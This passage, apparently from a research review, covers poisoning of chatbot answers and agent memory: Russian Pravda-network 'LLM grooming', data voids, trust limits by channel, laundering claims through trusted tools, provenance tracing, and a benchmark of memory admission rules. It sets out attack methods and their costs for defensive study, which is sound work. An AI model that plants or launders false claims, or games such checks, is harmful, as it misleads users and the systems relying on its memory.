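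Reliable publishers may be making it easier for adversaries to get their claims into training data by blocking AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 55.4% of news outlets with high factual accuracy block OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 3.7% of those with low accuracy. Attackers may not need their own websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how comments posted on other people's sites can reach training data.

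The Pravda network's influence on chatbots is disputed. A NewsGuard report, covered in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard used obscure prompts and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from those that identified it as disinformation. In the paper's test of four chatbots in April 2025, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions that mainstream sources had not covered. The paper therefore attributes them more to "data voids", topics with little reliable information, than to successful manipulation.

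A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), also found that the Pravda network had little direct presence. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Most of these citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

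Results look worse on topics chosen because reliable coverage is scarce. In the Global Disinformation Index study *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of these cases, and Claude in 28%.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral gave different answers on different attempts, including a plain yes. Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's claim and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. An admission rule needs this information about sourcing to identify the reports as copies.

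Blocking known propaganda sites is only a partial defence. In a small test on Claude, blocking the 191 sites on GDI's list cut the number of answers that drew on those sites from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that a blocklist missed most search results supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream outlets also carry such material.

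These studies measured chatbots' answers, many of which came from live web searches. They provide little evidence about what the network has changed in the models' weights.

### Limiting trust by channel

If attackers can imitate a good source, a designer can instead limit trust according to how a claim reached the system. Singh (2026) tested this idea in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* with a memory system called Nous. Nous stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as 0.9 for PostgreSQL and 0.1 for MongoDB, and updates these with Bayes' rule. Each new report has a reliability between 0 and 1, which determines how far it moves the probabilities.

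This kind of updating helps only if reports differ in reliability and the system has information about those differences. On part of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, it did no better than always keeping the latest value, because the conversations rarely contained conflicting reports of different quality. Singh then used artificial sequences of contradictory reports.

| Reliability given to the system | Correct with Bayes' rule | Correct when keeping the latest value |
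|---|---|---|
| The same for every report | 67.1% | 73.5% |
| The true reliability of each report | 100% | 74.3% |

In practice nobody supplies the true reliability, so Singh had a language model estimate it from the wording, rating definite statements as more reliable than hedged ones. Across four kinds of scenario in which confident statements were usually true, this method scored 100%, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. In a fifth kind, where the confident statements were false, it scored 0%.

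An attacker can easily create the fifth situation. When Singh wrote false statements about a move to MongoDB in a confident style, the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Hedged versions received 0.25. Nous therefore takes the lower of two scores:

reliability = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

Hedging can still lower a claim's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. Singh tested this rule by setting a low limit of 0.2 for the attacker's channel and adding false reports against four trusted reports. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

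| Rule | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limit trust by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a claim has two possible values, a report of reliability r multiplies the odds of the reported value by r/(1 − r). At 0.2 this is 0.25, so every false report of MongoDB makes MongoDB less likely. At 0.5 a report has no effect, and above 0.5 enough false reports will make MongoDB the more likely value. Singh found that the defence worked up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

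The safe limit on reliability is lower when there are more possible values. If there are six possible databases, a report with a reliability of 0.2 multiplies the odds of MongoDB against PostgreSQL by 1.25 under Singh's formula. About 70 such reports would outweigh four reports of PostgreSQL with a reliability of 0.9 each. A designer needs to set the limit based on the number of options, or count reports from the same origin only once.

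The limit also blocks true corrections. When correct reports arrived through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. If a maintainer announces a real move away from PostgreSQL on a forum the assistant distrusts, the assistant could become more confident in PostgreSQL. Treating distrusted reports as neutral would prevent that increase in confidence, but the assistant would still miss the correction.

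All these tests were synthetic, and Singh gave the system the correct trust level for each channel. They show that the rule can work if a designer already knows which channels to trust.

### Laundering and how to trace it

Laundering means passing a claim from an untrusted source through a trusted one so that the claim is treated as trusted. When Singh sent the false reports through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. The success rate fell back to 0% when the reports kept the trust level of their original source. Singh simulated this tracking of original sources but did not build it.

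Laundering also happens outside experiments. DFRLab's *Russia-linked pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, possibly getting around restrictions on sanctioned Russian outlets. A system that trusts Wikipedia would give a claim more credit there than on a Pravda site. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among agents with reputation scores. An attacker compromises a low-scoring agent, and a high-scoring agent then uses its output.

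A single agent can launder a claim by reading a malicious page and storing its own summary. A digital signature on the summary would correctly show that the agent wrote it, but not where the claim came from.

In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a system that records which stored entries influenced each new one and estimates how strongly. If every link in a chain from an outside source to a memory is stronger than a set threshold, the system treats the memory as untrusted. The agent can still recall the memory but cannot use it to justify a sensitive action, such as a payment.

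In a controlled test, an undefended agent failed against all three kinds of attack. Signatures stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the test does not show how the system would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

Long chains are harder to trace. Ouyang and Hou modelled a case in which the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further step, leaving about 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 would detect the influence at the first step but miss it at the fifth, so they recommend at most 0.10 for chains of five. A lower threshold will probably also make the system distrust more harmless memories.

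### Costs and traces

Researchers do not seem to have compared the costs of these attacks directly, so the estimates below are rough.

| Attack | Check it passes falsely | Cost and requirements | What an auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging true facts | Fit with known facts | Low; needs facts that suggest a false conclusion | Accurate posts, none of which establishes the conclusion |
| Earning trust, then lying | Track record | High; needs a long period of accurate claims | A dated record of claims, if someone kept one |
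| Taking over a trusted site | Track record | Varies with the site's security | Login records and a change in content |
| Writing on a trusted site | The site's reputation | Very low; needs a page that agents often read | The author's account and the page's edit history |
| Impersonation | Familiar name or appearance | Low; needs a system that does not check the exact source | A new address with no record of its own |
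| Laundering | The intermediary's reputation | Low if a trusted tool or agent already reads untrusted material | Almost nothing, unless the system recorded origins |
| Publishing for crawlers | Agreement among pages | High for a large network; works best where other coverage is scarce | Shared owners, repeated text and other production errors |

The people who run large networks can be careless. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 websites it studied had at least one article containing leftover instructions from the language model that wrote it. The attempts Microsoft found also left traces, because their links contained phrases such as "remember" and "trusted source" that a security team can search for.

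Arranged facts are much harder to investigate, because every post may be accurate and an honest reporter might have chosen the same ones. An auditor can show that the conclusion lacks support but may never prove that anyone intended to deceive.

In most of these cases, the auditor depends on what the system recorded at the time. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that current systems have no explicit way to check whether a new belief rests on reliable evidence from an independent source. For the MongoDB claim, a useful record would include the page's address and author, its text when the assistant read it, and any other memories that influenced the note.

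## Admission rules compared in shared agent memory

The experiments so far mostly tested one kind of admission rule at a time. Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MemTX, tested rules based on agreement, consistency and source type on the same invented scenarios. Their Correlated Promotion Benchmark uses a memory shared by several agents, where one agent can read a claim, restate it and resubmit it, making the claim seem to have a second supporter.

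### How the benchmark works

In each run, six agents work for six rounds. They read their assigned documents and the current shared memory, then propose one-sentence claims with citations. The admission rule admits or withholds each claim, and every agent can read the admitted claims from the next round on. At the end, a separate reader answers a question about the scenario using only the shared memory.

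In one scenario, an agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, and another reads that it appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a document from local records confirms Kyle's appointment. In other scenarios, one agent receives two documents at once, and the second may be an exact copy of the first, a reworded copy or an independent report. Li and colleagues wrote every document, so they knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. The admission rules could use only the claim, the text and type of its cited sources, and the shared memory.

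The experimenters ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each case the same model served as the six agents, the reader and, for the rule that needs one, the judge.

| Rule | When it admits a claim |
|---|---|
| Share all | Always |
| Majority vote | A cited source supports the claim and nothing visible contradicts it |
| Language-model judge | A model reads the claim, its sources and the shared memory, and chooses to admit it |
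| Independence vote | At least two cited sources support it, counting near-identical texts as one |
| Copy discounting | Enough support remains after the 2009 truth discovery method has discounted likely copiers |
| Source-type gate | A current official document supports it and nothing contradicts it |
| Mem0's write path | Always, but a model may merge the claim with existing memories |
| A-MemGuard's consistency check | A model finds it consistent with its sources and the five most similar memories |

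The last two rules come from published systems. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model compares each new fact with the ten most similar memories, then adds the fact, merges it into an existing memory, deletes a memory it contradicts, or does nothing. This keeps the store consistent and free of duplicates, but it favours newer claims, so the model would delete the PostgreSQL note when the MongoDB claim arrived.

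Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *A-MemGuard* to check memories when an agent reads them. The agent reasons from each retrieved memory separately, and the system drops any memory that leads to a different line of reasoning from the rest. They report that this cut attack success by more than 95%, assuming that only a small fraction of the memories are malicious. The benchmark instead uses the check to screen claims before they enter the store.

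### What each rule admitted

Each cell shows the percentage of false claims admitted, followed by the percentage of true ones.

| Rule | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
| Language-model judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 32 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
| Independence vote | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
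| Copy discounting | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 26 / 11 |
| Source-type gate | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

Only the source-type gate admitted a clearly larger share of true claims than of false ones, and with Llama even that difference disappeared. But the Llama figures are misleading, because Llama's agents kept restating claims and refusing a restatement loses no information. The gate admitted 38 of about 79 true claims from Qwen's agents and 40 of about 300 from Llama's. The reader's answers are a fairer test. The next table gives the range across the four models.

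| Rule | Reader gave a false answer | Reader gave the true answer, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Share all | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language-model judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 11–18% | 17% |
| Copy discounting | 11–18% | 15–17% |
| Source-type gate | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Mem0's write path | 32–51% | 63–75% |
| A-MemGuard's consistency check | 33–48% | 62–67% |

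By this measure the gate did much better than the other rules, but its success depends on how the experimenters labelled the documents. All the false claims it admitted came from the ten configurations per model in which a false claim carried an official label, so its error rate would have been higher with more such configurations and zero without them. In scenarios that paired a background fact with a later document, the gate admitted nothing, apparently because no official document supported the claims.

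The independence vote and copy discounting rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones. With each model, the independence vote admitted true claims only in the ten configurations where one agent saw two independent documents together. When the second document went to a different agent, the rule admitted nothing, probably because it counts only the sources cited in a single proposal. A designer could fix this by pooling citations for the same claim across agents.

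A-MemGuard's check admitted every false claim with Qwen and Claude, 99% of them with Gemma and 82% with Llama. With Claude, it also withheld about a third of the true claims. A false claim usually came with a document that supported it, so the check had no inconsistency to find. ConsistencyGate has the same limitation when it compares a note with the text it came from.

Mem0's write path admitted every claim. It merged up to 86% of them into existing memories, and most of these merges combined a false claim with a false memory. Merging made the store smaller but did not make the reader's answers much more accurate.

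Checking whether new claims fit those already in memory can favour false claims. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a trust gate on the memory of a group of debating agents. The gate initially rejected none of 122 planted false claims, and only three after several repairs. Each planted claim named something already in the memory's knowledge graph, but only 53% of the correct answers did, so familiarity was a poor guide to truth. The gate also controlled which old claims the system invalidated when new ones replaced them. It triggered 123 invalidations, including some of true claims, and the agents' answers got worse.

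### What a reader does with a false memory

When the shared memory held one false claim and no true rival, the reader repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of 553 cases, depending on the model. The reader had been told that the memories were vetted and that it should use nothing else, so it did roughly what it was asked to do. The result shows how important admission is when no later step checks the claim.

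A true claim in the same memory helped protect the reader from false ones. In 160 such cases, the reader gave only the false answer 15% of the time, though in another 46 cases it gave both answers. Claude mentioned the false answer in 16% of its cases and Qwen in 60%. With three or more false claims beside the true one, the reader gave only a false answer in 42% of 24 cases. All these cases came from scenarios like the county board one, where an official document had confirmed the truth, so they don't show that a rival claim without such confirmation would give the same protection.

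Coding agents usually have other sources of information besides their memories. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs in which an agent tried to fix real software bugs using one of three memory systems. Most of the memories it received were irrelevant, and it acted on only 714. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest made no difference or had an unclear effect. The share of bugs fixed with each system was within 0.4 percentage points of the share fixed without memory.

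False memories may therefore do less damage in ordinary coding than the benchmark suggests. But the experimenters planted no falsehoods, and the agent could read and run the code. An assistant that cannot reach the project's connection settings cannot check claims about them, much like the benchmark's reader.

### Copies, labels and independent errors

Li and colleagues also varied the form of a claim's support separately from its truth. For both true and false claims, the second document could be an exact copy, a reworded copy or an independent report. They added two versions of the independence vote. The first used a language program to test whether each document implies the other. The second used the experimenters' own record of what was copied, which no real system would have.

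Each cell shows the percentage of times the rule admitted the claim when the claim was false, followed by the percentage when it was true.

| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Independent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 55 / 50 | 57 / 55 | 80 / 93 |
| Independence vote | 0 / 0 | 72 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Independence vote, comparing meaning | 0 / 0 | 10 / 15 | 95 / 95 |
| Independence vote, with perfect knowledge of copying | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 90 |
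| Source-type gate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |

The ordinary independence vote compares wording, so it counts a paraphrase as an independent report. Comparing meaning caught most paraphrases. However, two honest reports of the same fact can also imply each other, so this version could admit independent reports only if they differed in some detail. Real reports of a database move might be too similar to be admitted.

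The gate rejected the reworded copies because they were ordinary web text, which it never admits. When the experimenters labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register document, the reader's rate of false answers under the gate rose from 0% to 70%. The independent reports also carried the official label, which explains why the gate admitted nearly all the false ones.

It therefore matters who assigns the label. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary software adds the source type and authority score to each claim, and agents cannot supply their own. This prevents an agent from passing off a web page as an official record. It doesn't help if the official record is wrong or its author copied the web page. Like Singh's limits on trust by channel, it also needs somebody to rate the sources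 correctly.

Even with perfect knowledge of copying, the independence vote admitted 95% of the false claims that had a second, independent source. This counts against independence less than it seems to, because in the models that ran both tests, the experimenters created as many false claims with independent support as true ones, so agreement could not be evidence of truth. In the earlier calculations, agreement between good independent sources was strong evidence because they rarely made the same mistake. The benchmark confirms that independent sources can share an error, but it can't show how often they do.

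Perfect knowledge of copying is also hard to approximate. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test for research agents, includes cases in which two chains of citations look independent but lead back to the same source. Looking only one step back along each chain would not reveal the shared source. Agents' own reports of what they relied on are no substitute. Li and colleagues told the agents to declare any shared memory behind a claim, and Qwen's agents declared none for any of their 78 claims in the main scenarios. *Memory Is a Derivation* notes the opposite risk, that a strict check may reject a valid memory because the provenance attached to it omits supporting evidence.

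Copying from the shared memory created few of the errors. When the experimenters stopped Claude's agents from reading the memory, claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but false claims admitted across 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27. Copying had mostly added agreement to falsehoods already in the documents. This test used the share-all rule, which ignores agreement, so copying might do more harm under a rule that counts supporters.

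### Sending doubtful claims to a person

A rule that detects possible copying does not have to refuse the claim. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, which groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event. GovMem then looks for counterevidence, checks where the claim applies, and decides whether to admit the claim, reject it or send it to a person.

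In synthetic tests, 60% of the claims admitted by a rule that counts repetitions were false or unsafe to store, compared with 4% of those admitted by GovMem. Qi and colleagues also tested several rules on 120 claims that people had labelled as safe or unsafe to store. Most of these claims came from records of agents in the researchers' own project.

| Rule | Unsafe share of admitted claims | Share of safe claims admitted | Share of all claims sent to a person |
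|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |
| Send every claim with dependent sources to a person | 3% | 88% | 49% |
| GovMem | 3% | 45% | 69% |

The simple rule of reviewing every claim with dependent sources was as safe as GovMem, admitted nearly twice as many safe claims and needed less human work. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, though, a version of the same rule admitted only 5 to 13% of true claims. This is probably mostly because each claim in the GovMem test came with a label for how its sources depended on one another, while the benchmark's version inferred this from similar wording. Designers may gain more from recording origins when agents first read a document than from adopting a more elaborate rule.

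GovMem did badly on records from outside the project. Qi and colleagues selected 133 claims from public records of coding agents, including many they already suspected were unsafe. Human reviewers judged that none should be stored automatically, but eleven had passed an automated verification step that wrongly counted things like standard messages from a testing program as proof. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of the labels, but there was no claim that both considered safe. Qi and colleagues also prepared a test of whether bad memories harm later decisions, but did not run it.

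### Discounting copies when a question arrives

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, leave copied memories in the store and discount them when an agent needs an answer. Their system, CAMA, retrieves ten memories and sorts them into up to six groups, each intended to represent one independent source of evidence. It averages the support within each group, so five copies count no more than one. If pⱼ is group j's share of the evidence, the effective number of independent sources is

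N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose five of the assistant's memories, all from the web page, name MongoDB, and one, from the connection settings, names PostgreSQL. A vote favours MongoDB by five to one. If CAMA sorts the memories correctly, there are two groups with a share of one half each, so N = 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The choice then depends largely on how reliable each group is. CAMA estimates reliability from the type of source, the past reliability of the agent that wrote the memory, and whether the memory records a direct observation. If the evidence is still insufficient, CAMA can search again or trace a memory to its origin, up to three times.

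In tests where copied memories outnumbered the correct evidence, CAMA found the right answer in 71.2% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 33.5% for majority voting and 60.7% for the best alternative. Without the grouping step, its score fell to 48.2%. When it grouped memories without using provenance, its score fell only to 63.4%, so CAMA could infer much of the copying from the memories' content. But Lin and colleagues made the copies by methods such as paraphrasing and summarising, and they seem to have trained CAMA on copies made the same way, so it may do worse on other kinds. It also used about 4.6 times as many tokens as ordinary retrieval.

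### Using more than one rule

Li and colleagues mostly tested the rules one at a time. In one exception, they put the source-type gate in front of Mem0, and the combination gave about the same rate of false answers as the gate alone.

A separate part of their benchmark also supports combining signals. It contains 400 test cases drawn from public datasets, such as collections of fact-checked claims, with a prescribed action for each. Two simple statistical models, trained to combine all the available features, chose the prescribed action about 65% of the time, compared with 48% for the best language-model judge and 37% for the best fixed rule. However, the prescribed actions came from a formula that counts independent sources, so the trained models may have learned the formula rather than how to recognise true claims.

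The shared memory allowed agents to contest, downgrade or replace claims, but none of the tested rules used these options or withdrew a claim. All 1,695 false claims that entered the memory across the runs stayed there. In the county board scenario, a rule that had admitted the claim about Maro Dain in the second round could have replaced it when the official record arrived in the fourth. The benchmark has not yet included a system such as MemTX, which could also withdraw any conclusions the agents had drawn from the replaced claim.
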